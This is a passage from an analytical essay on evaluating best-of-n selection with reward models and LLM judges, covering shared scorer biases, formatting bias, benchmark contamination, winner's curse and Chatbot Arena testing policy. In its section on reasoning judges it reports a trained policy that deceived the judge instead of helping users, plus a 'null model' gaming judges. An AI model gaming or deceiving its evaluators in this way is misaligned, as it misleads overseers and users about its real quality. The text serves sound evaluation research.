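This bias has a limited effect on best-of-n when each pool contains answers from only one policy, because a bonus that every candidate receives equally leaves their order unchanged. It can change the order if some candidates are more typical of the family than others, or if the pool mixes answers from several models. Zhou and colleagues avoided pools that mixed large models because the reward models tended to favour one of them. A reward model may also order familiar answers more accurately than unfamiliar ones,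 which would help one policy even without a bonus. Repeating the comparison with a reward model from an unrelated family would show whether the result depends on these effects.

The average reward score is a worse way to compare policies, because there the bonus counts in full.

Published best-of-n scores on open-ended benchmarks often reflect changes to more than one part of the system. An early example is Snorkel AI's 2024 entry on AlpacaEval 2.0, a small fine-tuned Mistral model that won 30.22% of comparisons with single answers and 34.86% with best-of-16. The policy and the judge stayed the same, so selection added the 4.6 points. But PairRM, which selected the answers, had also ranked the answers used to train the policy. The policy had already learned some of PairRM's preferences, so the same selection might have added a different amount to another model.

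In NVIDIA's 2025 work on a feedback-and-edit system, best of 2 scored 86.4 on Arena-Hard and best of 16 scored 88.5. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that eight times as many candidates helped. Bootstrapping the difference between the two runs would be a more sensitive test, because both answered the same prompts. The better-known score of 92.7 came with a different selection model and from a full system in which separate models draft an answer, write feedback on it and edit it. The 4.2-point gain over best of 16 therefore can't be attributed to a larger n. Attributing it to the selection model would require running both selection models on the same edited answers.

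In a NAACL 2025 paper, Yifan Song and colleagues applied off-the-shelf reward models to small language models and argued that best-of-n can help such models match or surpass GPT-4-Turbo. This compares a system made up of a small policy, many draws and a separate reward model with a single answer from a large model. It can show that the small model's pool contains good answers and that a system can find them, but it doesn't show that the small model is the better policy.

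### Controls for a fair comparison

A best-of-n score means more beside scores from the same candidates and judge. Suppose a developer reports that best-of-16 raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 52% to 56%, and then runs some further tests:

| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One answer at temperature zero | 52% |
| A random pick from the 16 candidates | 48% |
| The longest of the 16 candidates | 53% |
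| The reward model's pick | 56% |
| The judge's favourite of the 16, judged afresh | 70% |
| One answer from a 70-billion-parameter model | 57% |

The reported gain of four points compares the selected answer with one generated at temperature zero. Song and colleagues found that temperature-zero answers generally beat a single random sample, and here they do so by four points. The reward model's pick therefore beats a random pick by eight points, and this difference is due to selection alone. Someone testing the reward model needs the eight-point figure, although a user cares about the four-point gain.

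A selector with the judge's own preferences would have gained 22 points over a random pick. The reward model gained eight, or 36% of that. The judge's favourite is scored with a fresh verdict because judges are inconsistent. If all 16 candidates were exactly as good as the baseline model's answer and each verdict were a coin toss, at least one candidate would almost always win. Reusing that winning verdict would put the ceiling on the win rate near 100%, while a fresh verdict would put it at 50%. Even with fresh verdicts, the ceiling reflects the judge's preferences, and the user may prefer another candidate.

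Picking the longest answer gained five of the eight points. This doesn't prove that the reward model selects for length, because it may have picked different answers based on their quality. But the developer should report the average length of the selected and the random answers, with and without style control. Human votes in Frick and colleagues' data suggest that length is a concern. When people had preferred the shorter answer, several reward models picked it less than half the time. Starling-RM-34B picked it only 39% of the time, although it agreed with voters on 63% of all pairs.

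The comparison changes again if both systems get equal compute. The compute needed to write or read a token grows roughly with the number of parameters in the model. For each token of answer length, an 8-billion-parameter policy that writes 16 answers and a reward model of the same size that reads them use about 256 billion parameters' worth of compute, while the larger model uses 70 billion to write a single answer. In the invented results, the larger model therefore scores one point more with about a quarter of the compute. To match the larger model's compute, the smaller system could use only about four candidates. This count ignores the prompt. The small models may still be preferable if the hardware can't hold the large one.

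Finally, a comparison at only one value of n can mislead. In the invented example at the start, with the accurate reward model, the steady policy wins at n = 4 and the varied one wins at n = 16. Testing several values also shows whether the score has levelled off or begun to fall.

Most of these controls can share the same verdicts. Judging all 16 candidates for 500 prompts in both orders takes 16,000 verdicts instead of the usual 1,000. These are enough to score the random pick, the longest answer and any number of reward models, and to use the subset estimator for every n up to 16. Only the judge's favourite needs new verdicts. If the developer chooses the n with the highest score, that score is likely to be too high, so the developer needs other prompts to get a fair figure for that n.

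## When the reward model and the judge share the same errors

A higher win rate after selection shows that the judge prefers the selected answers. Concluding that the answers are better requires three premises.

1. On ordinary answers, the judge usually prefers the better one.
2. It still does so after a reward model has picked one of the answers.
3. The judge's errors are independent of the reward model's.

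On the room-booking question, the reward model and the judge both wrongly rank B, the tidy rewrite that breaks the user's other code, above A, the one-line fix. Only the reward model also ranks C above A. Best-of-n tends to return answers that the reward model overrates, and the judge can correct for this only when it doesn't overrate the same answers.

Even on ordinary answers, a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with a reference label. On average, the judges chose the labelled answer 92% of the time on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, but only 71% on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related preferences.

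Selection can make a judge less accurate in two ways. If the selected answers are unfamiliar to the judge and its verdicts become more random, win rates move towards 50% and the benchmark understates a real gain. If the selected answers have more of the features that the judge overrates, the benchmark overstates the gain. This overstatement doesn't occur when the reward model's errors are independent of the judge's, because choosing answers by reward score then doesn't raise the judge's average error.

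### How much of a gain can be bias

Suppose the two scores of an answer are

$$\text{reward} = Q + B + N_r, \qquad \text{judge} = Q + B + N_j$$

where Q is quality, B is a bias that both scorers share, and N_r and N_j are their separate noise. All four parts are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward score then has a standard deviation of √3. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the top reward score averages 3.06. Quality, bias and the reward model's noise each contribute a third of that, or 1.02. The judge's own noise plays no part in the selection and averages zero. The judge's score therefore rises by 2.04 while quality rises by 1.02, so half the measured gain is bias.

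If quality has variance 1 and bias has variance b², the bias accounts for b²/(1 + b²) of the gain in the judge's score. The table shows how this fraction changes with b at n = 16.

| Bias | Judge's gain | Quality gain | Share of judge's gain due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, variance 0.25 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 20% |
| Shared, variance 1 | 2.04 | 1.02 | 50% |
| Shared, variance 4 | 3.60 | 0.72 | 80% |
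| Only in the reward model, variance 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0% |
| Only in the judge, variance 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0% |
| None | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0% |

A bias acts like independent noise if only one of the scorers has it, or if both have biases that are unrelated. If the two biases have a correlation of 0.5, the judge's score rises by 1.53, and a third of that gain comes from bias.

Quality still improves in every row, so none of them shows overoptimisation. The judge's score also rises with n, and the share due to bias is the same at every n, so a plot of the score against n does not reveal the problem.

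The bias does more harm when a developer uses the benchmark to choose between reward models. Suppose the judge and one reward model share the bias, and another reward model doesn't have it. The judge prefers the biased model's selections to a fresh draw from the base policy about 82% of the time, and the unbiased model's about 70%. By true quality, the biased model's selections are better than the fresh draw 78% of the time, and the unbiased model's 83%. The developer would pick the worse reward model, and a larger benchmark would make them more confident in that choice.

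### Where shared errors come from

Models that learn from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on four-option questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that erred independently would agree more than 33% of the time. But when a reward model and a judge share an error, it inflates the score whatever its cause. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers.

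The three judges in Hossain and colleagues' test came from different companies, yet their errors on the RewardBench 2 pairs had an average correlation of 0.56. Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels, which make every judge that answers correctly look mistaken. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would still show a correlation of about 0.43.

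The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, which is encouraging for best-of-n systems that use a small reward model. However, the open-weight judges were prompted general-purpose models, not reward models trained on a frontier model's labels. Training on those labels could pass on the frontier model's errors.

A reward model and a judge can share errors even when they are different kinds of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, a separate class of grading model, and reports that the LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. Its data can't separate the possible causes, which include shared training data and disagreement among the human raters.

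Preference labels are a more direct source of shared errors. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and it also judges AlpacaEval. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback therefore learns the preferences of the same model that judges its selections on AlpacaEval.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for a similar bias, in which a judge favours models trained on its own answers. They trained copies of two small models, each on 30,000 answers from one of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The three large models then judged these "students" on Arena-Hard. For each pair of judges, the leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the two judges' average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 10/50, or 20%. The score is the average of this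 excess and Gemini's excess for its own student.

For students based on Qwen-2.5-14B, the score was 37.1% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 25.4% for Llama and Gemini, and 1.0% for GPT-4o and Llama. The score depends on disagreement between two judges, so it is also close to zero when both have the same bias, and the 1.0% therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased. The experiment trained policies rather than reward models, but a reward model trained on a judge's preferences could plausibly learn at least as much of the judge's bias as the policies did.

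### Bold text and lists

Bias toward length and formatting is the easiest shared bias to measure. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) made 200 pairs of answers for each kind of formatting by removing that formatting from answers and changing nothing else. An unbiased scorer would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Scorer | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
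|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained to remove several biases | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

All three reward models share the judge's preference for bold text, but two of them penalise emojis, which the judge rewards. So whether a bias is shared depends on the feature and the pair of scorers. In the OffsetBias row, the preference for lists is stronger than FsfairX's, which shows that removing some biases can strengthen another.

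Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0%. They then added pairs in which the answer with bold text was always preferred. When these made up 0.7% of the data, a few hundred pairs at most, the preference for bold text rose to 88.0%. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5%.

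The researchers drew up to 256 answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and selected among them with a reward model trained on both kinds of biased pair. Because of the reward model's bias, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose when the reward model was trained on the filtered data, so deleting formatted examples doesn't fully prevent the effect.

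These are moderate shifts for 256 candidates, and an answer with a list can be better than one without. The result shows that selection moves towards features that a judge is known to overrate, but not how much of a benchmark gain those features explain.

A reward model can learn to ignore specific kinds of formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained one with two outputs, using an extra loss to separate formatting from quality. This lowered the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little loss of accuracy on the original RewardBench. A developer must name and count the feature for the method to work, which is easy for bold words but hard for a falsely confident tone.

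### When the gold judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a much more extreme case. It adapts Gao and colleagues' design, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The researchers used the gold judge's labels to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. Some gave only a score, while others were also trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training policies by reinforcement learning.

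With the score-only judges, the gold judge's scores rose and then fell, a familiar sign of overoptimisation. With the reasoning judges, the scores kept rising, even though at least one policy was still reward hacking. When the researchers read 100 answers from this policy, which was based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it consistently deceived the judge instead of helping the user. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against such answers didn't stop it from rewarding them.

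The gold score didn't expose the problem this time, because the gold judge had the same weakness as the judge used in training.

The deception also worked on Arena-Hard v2.0, where the judge was GPT-4.1 and the prompts and comparison method were different. The table shows the scores of two Llama-3.1-8B policies, each trained with a different reasoning judge, and of OpenAI's much stronger o3.

| System | Creative writing, style control | Creative writing, no adjustment | Hard prompts, style control | Hard prompts, no adjustment |
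|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy whose training judge scored single answers | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| Policy whose training judge compared pairs | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 80.8% |

An 8-billion-parameter model scored almost as high as o3 on both parts of the benchmark by deceiving the judge. Style control lowered one of the model's hard-prompt scores by 11 points, but it can't detect deception. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that a "null model", which gives every prompt the same irrelevant reply, can achieve high win rates with LLM judges.

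The researchers also trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, this barely changed measured agreement with the gold judge, which was 85.1 without the reasoning and 85.9 with it, where 100 is perfect. But policies trained with the new judge did badly when the gold judge scored them. Training on the reasoning may have also copied the gold judge's blind spots, though the experiment doesn't isolate this. Two judges with nearly the same overall agreement led to very different policies, so agreement on ordinary answers is a poor measure of which errors two scorers share.

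Policies based on two Qwen models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't generalise to every model. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 are both OpenAI models, and a judge from another company might have caught the deception. The researchers didn't use Gemini 2.5, Arena-Hard's other default judge.

### What carries over to best-of-n

Those policies were trained with reinforcement learning, and the gold judge's scores began to climb quickly only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Best-of-n doesn't gradually discover answers in this way. It can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, so rare deceptive answers stay rare.

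In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the starting model used bold text in only 0.37% of answers, and training with PPO raised this to 22.7%. Best-of-16 sampling from the same starting model could return bold text in at most about 6% of answers, even if the reward model always ranked bold answers first. Matching PPO would take roughly 70 candidates per prompt.

The safeguard is weaker if the base policy has already been trained with reinforcement learning against a flawed judge, because deceptive answers may then be common. If 2% of its answers deceive the reward model, the chance that a pool contains at least one is 28% for 16 samples and 73% for 64. If the reward model always ranks such answers first, best-of-n will return one at those rates, and a benchmark judge with the same weakness will count it as a win.

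If the base policy doesn't have that problem, the main concern is shared errors in scoring features that already vary across its answers, such as length, use of lists or a confident tone. These errors have a smaller effect but are harder to notice, because each selected answer looks normal.

### Testing whether the answers improved

A common precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the reward model or the model that labelled its data. This should help against a judge's preference for its own family's style, but much less against errors that most models share. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers on Helm by only about two percentage points. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as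 the 0.40 among Gemini models.

Adding more judges has the same weakness. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of independent judges:

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

Three judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.56 provide only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. If the gain from selection is much smaller under a second judge than under the first, the first judge may share errors with the reward model. Finding the same gain under both doesn't rule this out, because the second judge may have the same bias.

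Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted labels. For a best-of-n system, these examples should include answers the reward model selected, because agreement on ordinary answers does not rule out failures that appear only after selection.

Human checks can supply the trusted labels. A direct test shows people the selected answer and a random candidate from the same pool, without saying which is which, and compares their preferences with the judge's. Even a small check can expose a gross failure, as when reading 100 answers revealed one that both the gold judge and GPT-4.1 had missed. Detecting small differences takes more comparisons. In the worked example, even people who judged quality perfectly would need about 500 comparisons for each reward model to distinguish true win rates of 78% and 83%.

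People can also share the bias. In the arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160, and the preferred answers used bold text more often. Better models may write longer answers, so this isn't proof of a bias. But if the reward model was trained on quick human votes, more quick votes are a weak check on it. Evaluators need the time and tools to run the code or look up the facts.

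Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem of shared taste, since scoring with an answer key or a program test doesn't reward headings or confidence. These tasks can also show how far to trust a judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the key, this overrated less accurate models, because their wrong answers were marked right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models.

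A developer can run the same comparison on selected answers. Suppose that, without seeing the key, the judge marks 60% of random candidates and 72% of selected ones as correct, while the correct shares according to the key are 58% and 64%. The judge's marks then show a gain of 12 points, when the true gain is six. This estimate of the inflation applies only to correctness on the tasks tested. Many hard prompts call for advice, explanation or design, for which no key exists. Li and colleagues found preference leakage to be strongest on subjective questions like these.

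## How a benchmark is overfitted

A benchmark score can mislead even when the judge makes no mistakes, because the developer may have fitted the system to the benchmark's prompts. The term "overfitting" is used loosely for three such practices, which have different effects.

Contamination means the test prompts, or answers to them, were in the training data of the policy or the reward model. Adaptive selection means the developer used the benchmark score to choose n, the temperature, the reward model or the checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training). Specialisation means training on prompts of the same kind as the benchmark's, but not on the benchmark prompts themselves.

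Suppose a system wins 50% of comparisons on every set of prompts, then wins 56% on Arena-Hard after some changes. The table shows invented results for the changed system, assuming one practice caused the whole gain.

| Practice | Arena-Hard | New prompts from the arena | Requests from a company's own customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| Adaptive selection among equally good settings | 56% | 50% | 50% |
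| Specialisation | 56% | 56% | 50% |

Anyone can download other models' answers to Arena-Hard's prompts and the judge's verdicts on them, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects. A policy trained on the winning answers could learn to reproduce them, even though the benchmark has no answer key. Developers can look for contamination by searching the training data for the test prompts, but a search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they have to compare scores on old and new prompts.

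Contamination makes a score a worse guide to new prompts, even when it happens by accident. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site sent to models from the company Cohere. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. A company that trains on its own logs could therefore train on a test prompt without looking at the benchmark.

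Adaptive selection can't be detected from the training data, only from the developer's records of what they tried or from a lower score on new prompts. Choosing settings by their benchmark scores is reasonable, since a developer has to choose them somehow, but it is wrong to report the winning score as if it came from the only attempt.

Specialising a model for one kind of question brings a real improvement for people who ask that kind of question. It becomes a fault when the developer presents the gain as general, or tests one model and releases another. In April 2025, a software developer's blog quoted a statement from the arena about Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (Willison, 2025). Meta had customised the version on the leaderboard "to optimize for human preference", and the organisers wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the publicly released version.

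### The best of ten submissions

Choosing the best of several submissions is itself best-of-n selection, with the submissions as the candidate answers and the benchmark as the reward model. The top score is therefore usually too high, an effect called the winner's curse.

Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the best score is on average 1.54 points too high. The winner's bootstrap confidence interval doesn't account for this bias, because it is calculated as if the developer had tested only that variant.

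The published intervals for Arena-Hard scores extend about 2.5 points on either side, which implies a standard error of about 1.3 points. Reporting the best of ten independent attempts would then inflate the score by about 2.0 points. Snorkel AI's published gain from selection was 4.6 points, and NVIDIA's gain from a larger n was 2.1. Picking the best of ten attempts could therefore produce nearly all of NVIDIA's gain, though these figures aren't evidence that either team did so.

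A best-of-n system also has many settings to try. Four values of n, four temperatures and four reward models make 64 combinations. If all 64 were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 3.0 points too high.

The errors are not fully independent, though, because every variant answers the same 500 prompts. If those prompts happen to suit the base policy, all the variants benefit, which doesn't help any of them win. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the inflation from choosing among ten variants falls from 2.0 points to 1.4.

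If the variants differ in true score, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true scores of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as the standard error in the first example. The top score then averages 2.18 points above the mean of the variants, and half of that lead is real. The developer is right to choose the winner but should expect it to score about a point lower on new prompts.

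### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Providers could test several unreleased models anonymously on Chatbot Arena and publish only one model's score. To find out how common this was, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Some attributions may be wrong because models can misreport who trained them, and the researchers couldn't identify another 14 models.

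They also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a provider could exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score, which would gain it 8.5 points over the average of the two.

The size of the effect is more contested. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the gain was about 50 points from 20 variants according to the text, but about 100 points from 10 according to a summary. Arena answered that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

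The two sides are closer than they appear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calculates that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. It then uses the √(2 log n) approximation to estimate that picking the best of 50 identical variants inflates the score by 17.7 points. The exact expected maximum is 14.3 points, which is not far from Arena's 11.

Much larger gains require real differences between the variants. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top-scoring variant of 50 scores about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points reflect real differences, and 4 are noise. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, argues that the simulation wrongly mixes real differences with noise, and that helping providers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

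That answers the criticism that most of the gain is a statistical illusion, but it doesn't make the competition fair. A provider that tests 50 variants can choose a better model than a provider that tests only one. It may also choose the variant that arena voters like most, which may not be the best for other users.

Researchers and Arena still disagree about whether all providers had the same chance. Singh and colleagues believe only some providers knew they could test several variants, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since the experiments in *The Leaderboard Illusion* used Cohere's models and data. Arena also promised to state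 explicitly that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier policy was unclear.

### What the platform changed

Arena's strongest argument is that a live leaderboard keeps collecting votes. If the winning variant gets 3,000 new votes after its release, on top of the 3,000 used to select it, the inflation from noise falls by half, and it disappears entirely if the leaderboard counts only the new votes.

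Under a later policy, from September 2025, LMArena (as the platform was then called) marked a newly released model's score as preliminary if its votes came from anonymous testing, until enough fresh votes had arrived. In its reply to the study, LMArena had proposed requiring 2,000 fresh votes when more than ten variants were tested in parallel, but the policy doesn't specify a number.

By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* let providers list a model shortly before its public release if they confirmed in writing that it was identical to the release version. This requirement addressed the problem that arose with Llama 4 Maverick. The policy also prohibited stopping a test of a public model once it had begun.

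Providers can still select among variants privately. Arena's October 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets no numerical limit on variants, and providers still receive the results privately and can withdraw a model. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit and for every tested variant's score to be published permanently.

Arena-Hard uses the same 500 hard prompts every time, so rerunning the judge does not remove the advantage of a setting that won because it suited those prompts. A live leaderboard can correct for this as new prompts come in.

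### Training on arena conversations

Private testing also gives providers data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Adding variants increases a provider's share. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

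To measure how much arena data helps, they fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with the same amount of training but different shares of arena data. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to Arena-Hard's prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check whether any improvement was general.

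| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 26.4 points, from 23.5% to 49.9%, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 112%. This is far more than the published best-of-n gains, and the researchers did no tuning.

Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard. The objection is sound, and the NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* now specifies that the gain was on Arena-Hard. But the finding is just as important to anyone who relies on Arena-Hard scores.

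Singh and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of overfitting, but specialisation is the more cautious reading, because a model can become much better at answering open-ended requests without learning more of the facts that MMLU tests. A more informative check would use open-ended requests from outside the arena and a different judge. Contamination may also have contributed, because the paper doesn't describe removing Arena-Hard's prompts from the training data. Arena battles contain answers as well as prompts, so some of the gain could also come from better examples to imitate.

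The arena's prompts differ from what many people ask. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A model trained for the arena's users may work well for programmers but disappoint a literature teacher.

### When the reward model has seen the prompts

Contamination can enter a best-of-n system through the reward model even if the policy's training data is clean. Arena-Hard's prompts come from public arena conversations, which are also a natural source of preference data. Aouad and colleagues, for example, used arena prompts to train their reward models, but this isn't contamination because they didn't evaluate on Arena-Hard.

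Suppose the user with the room-booking bug had pasted her question into the arena and voted for a one-line fix over a long rewrite. If the arena published her conversation, a developer could train a reward model on her vote, and a benchmark could include her prompt. The reward model might then rank the one-line fix first on this prompt but still prefer long, confident explanations for other bugs. The benchmark score would rise without other users getting better answers. A search of the policy's training data would not reveal the overlap, because the prompt was in the reward model's training data instead.

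A contaminated reward model can inflate a benchmark score only to a limited extent, because it can only choose among the answers that the policy gives. If its errors have four times the variance of answer quality, best-of-16 raises quality by 0.79 standard deviations on new prompts, while a perfect reward model would raise it by 1.77. If the reward model had learned to choose perfectly on a tenth of the benchmark's prompts, the average gain on the benchmark would be 0.89, which would overstate the benefit of selection by about 12%. A contaminated policy has no such limit, since it can produce answers that it would never have produced without the contamination.

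A developer can test for this by comparing the gain from selection on benchmark prompts that match the preference data with the gain on the rest. The matches should include near-duplicates, which can be found, for instance, with the embedding comparison that Singh and colleagues used. With 50 matching prompts out of 500, the standard error of a score on the matching set is about 4 points, so the test would detect only a large difference.

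The repetition rates in *The Leaderboard Illusion* show how easily the same prompt can appear in both a benchmark and a training set, but not how many of Arena-Hard's prompts are in any particular reward model's training set. That number depends on the dataset and how its developers filtered it.

Even after the matching prompts are removed, a reward model trained on arena votes still learns what arena voters like, so it may well do better on Arena-Hard than on requests from other people.

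### How often Arena-Hard gets new prompts

Fresh prompts are the most direct remedy for contamination. When LMSYS (2024) launched Arena-Hard in April 2024, it listed using new, unseen prompts as one of three aims for a good benchmark. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* lists "Frequent Updates" as an advantage over MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which it calls static.

In practice, renewal has been slow, and the available record shows only one in two and a half years. The second version followed about a year after the first. In May 2026, LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page still dated the dataset's last update to 1 May 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no new version between April and October 2026, though it mainly covers the live leaderboards and might have left one out.

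Renewing a benchmark's prompts is probably affordable. At the developers' estimates of about $500 for selecting the prompts and $20 for evaluating each model, renewing a leaderboard of 30 models would have cost about $1,100 in 2024. A bigger obstacle is that scores on new prompts can't be compared with older scores, so researchers who want to compare with published results have a reason to keep using the old prompts.

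Newly collected prompts aren't always new, because people repeat themselves. In 2024, the de-duplication that Li and colleagues described in their post on the arena's hard-prompts category removed about 8.6% of the votes. A benchmark's developers would have to check new prompts against older public data before using them. New prompts from the same site also don't reduce specialisation.

### Private sets, fixed settings and a second benchmark

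A private test set keeps the prompts out of public training data, but the organisers still have to send them to the developer's servers to test a model that runs there. Singh and colleagues point out that providers who serve their own models can collect every arena prompt sent to them. Providers could also collect a private benchmark's prompts unless they had agreed to delete the data. A private set also doesn't prevent adaptive selection if the organisers report a score for every attempt.

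A developer can prevent overfitting by writing down n, the temperature, the reward model and the judge before running the benchmark, and then reporting the result whatever it is. This takes almost no effort, but it only works if the developer chose those settings using prompts outside the benchmark.

If no other prompts are available, the developer can choose the settings on half of the benchmark and report the score on the other half. With 250 prompts instead of 500, the interval widens from about 2.5 points on either side to about 3.5, but the score no longer includes the luck that helped those settings get chosen. A developer who has already used the whole benchmark can at least report how many combinations they tried.

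A second benchmark can reveal all three practices if it differs from the first in the right way. Arena-Hard v2.0 is a weak check on a system tuned on v0.1, because its stronger baseline model lowers win rates even without overfitting. Wild-Hard-Auto is a better check for specialisation because its prompts come from ChatGPT users. But if it uses the same judge, answers that exploit the judge's errors will score well on both benchmarks. A developer who starts using scores on the second benchmark to choose settings needs a third benchmark to check for overfitting.
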